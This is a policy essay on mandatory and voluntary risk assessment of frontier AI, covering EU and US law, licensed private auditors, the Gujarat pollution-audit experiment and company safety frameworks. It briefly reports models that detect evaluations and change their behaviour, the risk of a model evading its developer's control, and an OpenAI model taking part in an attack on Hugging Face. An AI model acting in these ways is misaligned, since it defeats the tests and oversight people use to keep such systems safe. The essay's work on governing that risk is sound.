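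Of the three, only the EU AI Act requires an assessment in its own right. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must test it, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the Union. A code of practice sets out the method. The Commission can ask for documents, examine the model and, as a last resort, order the developer to withdraw it. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is about $600 million. But the Commission has held that power only since August 2026, so there is hardly any record of its use. On paper, European law includes all five functions of a required assessment, but the independent check happens only if the Commission decides to carry one out.

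### Outsiders bear the harm

The argument for going further than publication begins with the premise that a company has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that harms strangers and costs more than the company owns.

An alternative to required assessment is to make developers pay for damage afterwards. That works tolerably for ordinary accidents, where courts see many similar cases and the company survives to pay. It works badly for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company, and insurers have no past cases they could use to price that risk. Assessment before release is attractive because it can be done without waiting for a disaster.

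Yet an assessment alone does not make the developer bear any of the cost of outside harm. Suppose a law forces Larch to estimate its risk, and Larch finds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. Larch now knows about the danger but still has little financial reason to remove it. The argument from outside harm therefore supports a duty to assess that carries a consequence, such as a power to delay the model. Warner's July bill only partly meets this standard, because it lets a developer ignore the NSA's guidance.

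Executives who care about strangers may act on such a finding anyway, but competition makes that harder.

### Rivals punish the careful company

Suppose a six-week delay would cost Larch $50 million if its rivals also waited, and $500 million if they did not, because customers would leave. Larch's owners value the extra safety at $200 million, so they would accept a shared delay but refuse to wait alone. If the rivals are in the same position, nobody waits, even though every company would prefer that they all did. A promise to wait can fix this only if each company trusts the others to keep it, while a law can fix it even without that trust.

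In 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step. No law required either company to accept this setback.

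Amodei calls his theory of why this can work a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he writes that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Customers and reporters can have a similar effect. He believes these pressures are strong, but he grants that commercial competition pushes companies the other way, and he still wants a law. His evidence is his own account of his company's recruiting, so it deserves some caution. It also concerns practices that help with hiring, and a careful internal review can't do that if nobody outside the company hears about it.

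Competition does not always stop a company from being careful. It is more likely to do so when the company is behind or short of money, or when a precaution would take months. The competition argument also creates a problem for supporters of mandatory assessment, because an American law binds only developers within its reach, and a Chinese rival could continue without the same precautions. The EU partly addresses this by applying its requirements to models sold there, wherever they were trained, but it cannot bind a company that does not want European customers.

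### Outsiders cannot see the risk

Customers mostly cannot recognise careful developers, so they cannot reward them. A hospital comparing two models sees prices and benchmark scores, and both developers say they tested thoroughly. The hospital will not pay extra for better testing it cannot see, and the developer that skimped on testing can charge less.

Market pressure can lead companies to publish their test results voluntarily, but only when outsiders can check what they publish. Economists reason that a company with excellent results will want to publish them. Customers will then suspect the companies that stay silent, so the second-best will publish as well, until only the worst have anything to hide. Without outside checks, however, a developer can choose an easy test, run it on an earlier version of the model, or stop testing once the results are reassuring. Amodei, who has an interest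 in being believed, makes much the same point in arguing for embedded evaluators. He writes that without them, it is hard for the public to trust what AI companies say about safety.

Hidden information alone justifies only a duty to publish and someone to verify what is published. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) helps explain why many people want more. It uses tests drawn from political theory to rate six ways of governing AI, from oversight of the software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. Its accountability test requires that outsiders can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can make the organisation justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences.

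American regulation of AI in medical devices passes all three. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale and report injuries afterwards, advisory committees question them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall. Voluntary commitments do worst on questioning. A laboratory may publish hundreds of pages about a model, but no forum can make it justify its decision to release the model. The Accord's board committee can ask hard questions, but it is part of the company. Even SB 53 leaves this gap, since California can sue a developer for making a false statement or breaking its own framework but cannot require it to explain why it judged a risk acceptable.

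Rost acknowledges that one person assigned all the ratings and that six cases cannot show whether voluntary commitments do badly because the models are so capable or because the companies designed weak commitments. The second explanation gives more reason to hope that a law would work better than a pledge, because a legislature can change the design.

### The least careful company and the broken pledge

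Averages are a poor guide to this kind of danger. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, and a sixth, which skipped its biology tests, has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5.5%. Eliminating the risk from the five careful developers would lower it only to 5%, while making the sixth as careful as the others would lower it to 0.6%.

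Nearly all the benefit of risk assessment comes from assessing the company least likely to join a voluntary scheme. This is probably the best single argument for a legal duty, and it applies even if every company that signs a pledge behaves admirably, because most of the danger can lie with companies that don't sign.

A law can make reluctant developers assess their models only if its thresholds include them and it can be enforced against them. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model on rented computers and avoid most of those duties. A foreign developer that posts its model's weights online may avoid all of them.

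Even a company that joins a voluntary scheme can leave it. A pledge is easy to keep until a test finds something alarming just before a launch, when the company has the most to gain by dropping it. Anthropic, for example, has a new rule that bars a frontier model from helping with research on its successors for 14 days. Lotz reports that the company calls the rule experimental, and it can end the rule whenever it likes.

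Governments also reverse their policies. The American reporting duty rested on an executive order, which made it about as easy to withdraw as a corporate promise. Repealing an act of Congress takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's agreement. The argument from broken pledges therefore supports a statute rather than another executive order.

### Objections

Governments may not have the staff to assess AI risks well. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency-management office, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The definitions in these bills can also require expert judgement. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, excludes risks from information that the public could find in much the same form elsewhere. An official applying that exclusion to a model's advice on growing a virus would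 need to know the scientific literature about as well as a working virologist.

Supporters can answer that they have chosen agencies with some of the right skills. The NSA knows about hacking, and the Energy Department's laboratories know about weapons. Amodei would let a licensed private body do the work instead. An office that examines every frontier model should also learn faster than one that sees only the models companies choose to show it. But King & Spalding point out that Warner's July bill does not explain what happens if testing is unfinished after 21 days, or how a developer could dispute a result. An agency short of experts would soon face both problems.

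The objection about delay is a serious one for some of the proposed notice periods. Larch's six weeks would be long enough for the 21 days in Warner's July bill but not for the 45 days in the September bill, so under the later bill Larch would have to postpone its launch or hand over a model it had not finished training. If it handed over an unfinished model, officials would test something different from what customers eventually get. Developers keep adjusting a model almost until release, so a longer notice period makes this mismatch worse. A shorter period with a second check of the final version would probably catch more. SB 53 avoids the problem by letting a developer publish its report on the day of release.

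A third worry is that an official test would make people trust a model more than they should. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and argues that disclosure loses much of its value for such systems. A government that ran the tests could be fooled in the same way as the developer. This weakness of the tests affects voluntary schemes just as much, but the law makes it worse in one respect, because a customer or a judge may give an official pass more weight than a company's own claim. Warner's July bill avoids this by never issuing approvals, but it therefore gives nobody the power to refuse one. Legislators who want assessments to have real consequences will have to accept some risk of false comfort, and can reduce it by having the assessor state what the tests did not cover.

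David Sacks, the White House adviser, makes the most political objection, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI. In September, he had told an interviewer that the alarm over AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers, CBS News reports in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei had acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the company's support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture.

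The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

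The angriest critics of this draft were people who want strict regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and attacks that statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The company said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

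"Capture" therefore covers two opposite complaints. Sacks fears rules so heavy that only large companies can comply, while Hashim fears rules so light that they protect large companies from anything stricter. The leaked draft fits Hashim's complaint much better. Both complaints are reasons to judge each clause on its content, whether or not companies support it. Exempting small developers answers much of Sacks's concern but creates the gap already described. Hashim's concern is harder to answer because it depends on details such as who pays the assessor. Under the leaked draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Companies pay their financial auditors in much the same way. An evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, unless someone else can take away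 its right to do the work.

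## The case for private assessors licensed by government

Supporters of licensing want a middle position between voluntary testing and state assessment. Private firms and non-profits would do the testing, but a public body would license them and revoke the licence of any assessor that went easy on a client. The risk of losing its licence would give an assessor a reason to be strict even if that displeased the client. The idea appeals to people who doubt that a government can hire enough specialists to examine every frontier model, but who also don't trust companies to assess their own models.

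### How licensing would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the fullest account of the idea and builds on an earlier version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments struggle to turn a goal such as "safe" into technical requirements. They add that industry standards bodies know more about the technology, but that voters have no say over these bodies, even though many choices about AI involve values as well as engineering. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have governments set the goals and let private "regulators" compete to find ways of reaching them.

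Their worked example concerns biological weapons:

1. The government states an outcome, such as high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to get better at making dangerous toxins.
2. An expert group licenses red-teaming companies whose methods can establish this.
3. By a set date, every frontier developer must sign a contract with a licensed company and pay its fee.
4. The assessor tests the model. The government can authorise it to impose requirements on the developer or collect fines.
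5. The expert group keeps checking the assessors' work, and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Larch could choose its assessor and switch to another, so assessors would compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on strictness, because each has to show the government that it achieves the required outcome. An assessor that invented a faster way to find dangerous abilities could win clients from its rivals, which would give investors a reason to fund better tests.

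The difficulty is in checking whether the assessors are effective. A government can count crashes to judge assessors of self-driving cars, but five years without a biological attack would not show that assessors of biological weapons risk were any good. The expert group would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the knowledge that governments are short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials would still need technical expertise, but argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies. This advantage holds for AI in hiring or banking, but it mostly disappears for frontier AI, where there may be almost as many assessors as developers.

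### Compulsion or a reward

Hadfield and Clark's scheme is mandatory for developers, and only the assessors are private. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of markets for private regulation, also assumes that the government can make AI companies work with at least one regulator before they deploy advanced systems. Other versions do not assume the government has this power, and instead offer developers a reward for joining.

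*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could ask one of these bodies to certify it and would then be audited every year. In return, while certified, it would be immune from lawsuits over injury or damage that other people caused by misusing its models. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the AI policy organisation Fathom and two think tanks, compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone.

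The protection would not cover a developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or one whose model escaped during internal use and harmed somebody. Ball also suggests that legislators could limit it to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

In the earlier example, Larch was worth $20 billion and its expected loss from a disaster was $20 million. If the danger came from customers' misuse, full protection from lawsuits would be worth about $20 million to Larch, so it would accept a certifier's demands up to roughly that cost. In return, the victims of a disaster would give up their claim to Larch's $20 billion. The public gains if certification reduces the danger by more than the fear of lawsuits did, which may not be hard, since that fear was a weak incentive. But if a certifier asked for $100 million of precautions, Larch might forgo certification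 and risk being sued.

Offering immunity also attracts the wrong companies. A start-up with few assets gains little from immunity because it has little to lose in a lawsuit, however dangerous its model is. Ball wants his scheme to compete with the existing legal system, and developers who prefer that system can stay in it. The scheme therefore doesn't reach the careless developers who account for most of the danger.

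Certifiers could also compete to be the most lenient. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every company it certified loses its immunity. This would give careful developers good reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it might also make officials hesitate to revoke a licence. If a certifier had certified three of the six largest developers, for example, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, including any that had done nothing wrong.

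### California's law

California came close to adopting something like Ball's plan. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, which Senator Jerry McNerney carried. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The original had the attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued the developer of a certified model, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could become a "strategic asset". By mid-2026, according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill instead created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for advanced safety.

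Legislators removed both the presumption and the commission. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the senator's office. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing risk. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

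The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), places strict requirements on assessors but few on developers. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. No developer has to hire an IVO. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but need not report its findings. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer thus gets some legal benefit from an audit, though far less than the original bill offered.

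### Overseeing the auditors

Miles Brundage, who leads the institute AVERI, and his colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. They model it on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, make people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company, and standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

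Under this proposal, governments could create demand for audits without relying mainly on a legal duty. They could require audits of the AI they buy, particularly for health care and defence, and require their AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A developer might then commission an audit to win a hospital contract or get a lower premium. This could reach many companies, but it would put little pressure on a developer that sells only to consumers or gives its model away.

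The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would see a summary. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because developers keep changing their models and an old assessment would reveal little about a retrained one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) goes further on independence by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A developer would therefore fund its audit without choosing the auditor or paying it directly. The memo argues that capable private assessors under public oversight are more important now because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and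 independence of federal agencies.

Only the California scheme has become law, and the others remain proposals. They differ most on who can refuse an assessment and who picks the assessor:

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What a failed assessment triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Fines or required changes |
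| Ball's private governance | No | Developer, by implication | Developer, from a licensed list | No immunity from lawsuits over misuse |
| SB 813 | No | Developer may pay | Developer | Nothing directly |
| AVERI's proposal | Only where buyers or insurers insist | Usually the developer; other models under study | Developer, under standard terms | Possible loss of contracts or insurance |
| The Federation's clearinghouse | No | Developers, through a common fund | The clearinghouse | No penalty among its four main recommendations |

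The proposals agree on a good deal, but they are not independent, since Ball and Bri Treece of Fathom are both among Brundage's co-authors. Their shared confidence in private assessors needs supporting evidence from places where governments have tried them.

### When the client pays

In four of the five designs, the developer chooses its assessor and usually pays it directly. SB 813 bars an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result. This prevents the crudest abuse, but a developer unhappy with its result can still hire a different assessor the next year.

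Suppose an assessor expects $50 million in future profit from five equally valuable clients. It has found something alarming about one of them, Larch, and expects Larch to leave if it reports this. An honest report would cost the assessor $10 million. A lenient one would cost it all $50 million if the government found out and revoked its licence, so leniency is more profitable if the chance of being caught is below one in five. If the assessor had only two clients, worth $10 million each, an honest report would still cost it $10 million, but losing its licence would cost only $20 million. Leniency would then be more profitable if the chance of being caught were below one in two.

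Frontier AI looks more like the second case. If three assessors split the six companies that signed the White House Accord evenly, each would have two clients. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI, and that assessors may help their clients cheat on the government's goals. The companies hire the Accord's external auditors themselves, so those auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they have no government licence that could be revoked.

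Credit ratings are the best-known example of this conflict. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis the company selling the debt usually paid for the grade. Many governments also used the grades in financial regulation, so both investors and regulators depended on grades that the sellers had usually paid for.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that point to bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's grades for bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing grades was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that two agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies.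 The grades differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. A difference in skill could explain a gap between the agencies, but it would not easily explain why the gap grew with the money involved.

Supporters of licensing can reply that, as Hadfield and Clark point out, the agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight, which licensing would provide. The failure of 2008 is therefore strong evidence against unsupervised assessors but weaker evidence against licensed ones.

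Assessors also depend on AI companies for more than fees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, on a model from the same family. This does not show that METR softened its findings, but an assessor that needs a company's model and computing power would still depend on that company if somebody else paid its salaries.

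### The experiment in Gujarat

Licensing did not stop private assessors in the Indian state of Gujarat from filing false reports. In 1996 the state's High Court made environmental audits compulsory for highly polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had most of the safeguards that AI proposals now recommend. The Board recertified each audit team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void that auditor's reports on other plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

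The Indian audit system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Officials assumed that the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. They were therefore unlikely to catch an auditor who lied, so the threat of decertification had little force.

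Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor whom the researchers chose at random and who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days later. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

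Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones. This is perhaps the most important result for anyone designing a licence. Licensing selects for qualified and reputable people, but in Gujarat the honesty of the same licensed firms varied with who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their readings.

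The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because better information changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over.

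Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. The Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

### From pollution to AI

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so its results don't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign bonuses at random. The reforms also depend on one another. Assigning auditors at random would do little if the fee were too low to pay for the work, and even a generous fee would not help much without checks on that work.

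The package is hardest to apply to AI where the assessor has to measure something. Two teams that sample the same drainpipe with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or dishonest. But teams testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may use different prompts, tools and volunteers and honestly reach different answers. A recheck could not reliably distinguish a lenient assessor from a less skilled one. A bonus for agreeing with the recheck could make things worse by encouraging every assessor to run the same familiar test instead of looking for dangers the others had missed.

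Some of an AI auditor's work is much more like testing what comes out of a drainpipe, because it checks matters of fact, such as whether Larch tested the final version of its model and who can access the weights. A public body could recheck a random fifth of these findings and expect a competent auditor to have got them right. The case for copying Gujarat's reforms is therefore strong for verifying a company's claims and much weaker for judging what a model can do.

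The small number of developers makes random assignment harder too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if there were three assessors and six developers, an assessor could expect to meet the same developer again soon and might still want to stay on good terms. It might also need months to learn how a developer trains and stores its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs, which saves effort but gives the auditor and client more time to get comfortable with each other.

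The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse comes closest to Gujarat's reform, but a large difference is that developers could choose whether to join. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, although roughly 30% filed none in a given year. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund, so nobody tested whether companies would volunteer to pay for an auditor they could not choose. A developer that expected a bad report could avoid an unwelcome auditor just as effectively by declining to opt in as by dismissing one.

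Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution when the Board, which could cut off their electricity, began to receive honest reports. SB 813 gives no California agency a comparable power over a developer whose audit goes badly, and it does not require anyone to report the bad result to a state agency.

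## Whether firms build testing when no law requires it

Suppose testing its new model and fixing what the tests reveal would cost Larch, the imagined developer, $100 million, including sales lost by launching late. The work would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%, preventing $500 million of expected harm, five times the cost. But Larch expects to bear only a tenth of any harm, through damages and lost customers, so its own expected gain is $50 million. An owner who cared only about money would skip the testing.

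Larch would break even on testing if it bore a fifth of the harm, because a fifth of $500 million is $100 million, which is what the testing costs. It could come to bear that share without any duty to test if legislators made it easier for victims to sue, or if customers became quicker to leave after an accident. A large customer could also insist that Larch carry $10 billion of insurance. An insurer that charged only for the expected loss would charge $200 million to cover the untested model and $100 million to cover the tested one, so the discount would pay for the testing. But the insurer would need a way to check that Larch had done it.

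A company gains from testing when *s* × Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears, Δ*p* is how much testing reduces the chance of an accident, *H* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of testing and delay. A frightening incident might persuade Larch that the chance of an accident is 10% and that testing would halve it. Testing would then be worth $250 million to Larch, even if it bore only a tenth of the harm. Larch would also choose to test if its rivals agreed to wait too, since delay might then cost so little that *C* fell to $40 million.

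This arithmetic suggests that firms will do a fair amount of voluntary testing, with more after a scare and less where precautions are expensive or rivals won't take the same precautions. The record since 2023 fits that prediction quite well.

### The first frameworks

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and helps its members share what they learn. No American law required any of them to test for catastrophic risks. In the example, the Forum lowers *C* because four companies that share a testing method need not each invent one, but it cannot make a member use the method.

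Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In it, Anthropic made if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft. OpenAI announced its own plans, including a "Preparedness" team, ahead of the British AI summit that autumn, and published a framework in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

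Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its policy, which it hoped would start a "race to the top". Rivals did adopt similar frameworks, but they had other reasons to do so besides Anthropic's example. President Biden signed the order that created the reporting duty in October 2023, before either rival had published its framework. A company that expects a law has a good reason to write its own rules first, since legislators may copy them. California and New York later required developers to publish similar frameworks.

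Anthropic's policy led to some costly work. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. No American law required these filters, which Anthropic says it developed to comply with its own policy.

### What companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and to publish frameworks. Only three already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI and Minimax in China. Of the other two,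 IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The summit commitment therefore led most signatories to write a document, including several that had shown little sign of doing so, but the other 40% did not. It had no effect on developers that never signed.

The newest edition of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows what the twelve frameworks contain:

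| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
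| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies cover all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi-based G42. The elements that every company includes restrict it least, because a promise to have safeguards and some kind of oversight requires little until somebody specifies how good they must be. Companies more often leave out the promises that could stop a launch or produce an unwelcome test result.

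The frameworks also cover different dangers. G42's covers biological threats and hacking. Google DeepMind's adds manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Cohere's mainly covers everyday harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. METR counts an element as present if the framework addresses it, so the table shows how common each element is but gives little evidence of how well firms carry it out.

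### What changed after January 2025

Companies kept testing after President Trump revoked the reporting duty on 20 January 2025. Eighteen days later, OpenAI (2025) restated the commitments it had made at earlier summits. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February, in time for the Paris summit. They had promised these at Seoul while the duty was still in force, so the frameworks are evidence that companies kept to their plans after the repeal, but not that they acted to replace the duty.

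OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised in April of that year, tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI that improves itself. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed strong safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision made previously compulsory testing for disinformation optional.

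The most disputed change was a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

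Those conditions are worth having, particularly the public announcement, which would let critics and customers react. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the other three. The clause also ties OpenAI's precautions to the behaviour of the least careful frontier company. In the Larch example, a reckless rival makes delay more expensive, and the clause lets that expense change the decision. A company without such a clause would feel the same pressure, so OpenAI deserves some credit for putting the clause in writing.

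Anthropic had been loosening and tightening its policy since 2024. In October 2024 it changed the interval between full rounds of evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic's own list of its lapses includes a round that finished three days late. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that there were too few such people to greatly affect the risks the standard addressed.

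The old policy publicly committed Anthropic not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which most readers took as a promise to pause if necessary. The February 2026 rewrite went much further than earlier changes and dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, Anthropic moved security strong enough to stop theft by governments from its own commitments to its industry recommendations.

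Anthropic's explanation is close to the calculation above. It could implement ASL-3 on its own, but it expects that later safeguards may be impossible without collective action. Its tests no longer clearly showed whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case when it asked others to act. It also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the new policy at first, then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that rivals will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

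Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that it uses only internally and explains why it went ahead. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, which Williams and Freund consider narrow. Anthropic's disclosures give the public more information than the American reporting duty ever did, though the company has made fewer promises about when it would stop.

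By July 2026 Anthropic had amended the policy four more times. One change let a trust that helps oversee the company request an outside review. Another narrowed the group of staff entitled to see an unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if the company had a clear lead with an extremely capable model, it would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its close competitors had strong safeguards, it would match them, and delay if necessary. If a close competitor had weak safeguards, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it does not commit to doing so. The public would most want a developer to stop in this last situation, and Anthropic thinks it likely enough to plan for.

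METR's table predates the rewrite, so it still credits Anthropic with the old conditions for halting.

### Restraint in 2026

Companies halted AI work several times in 2026 without an order from any regulator. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July the company suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed. News of an attack on Hugging Face in which an OpenAI model took part also came out that month.

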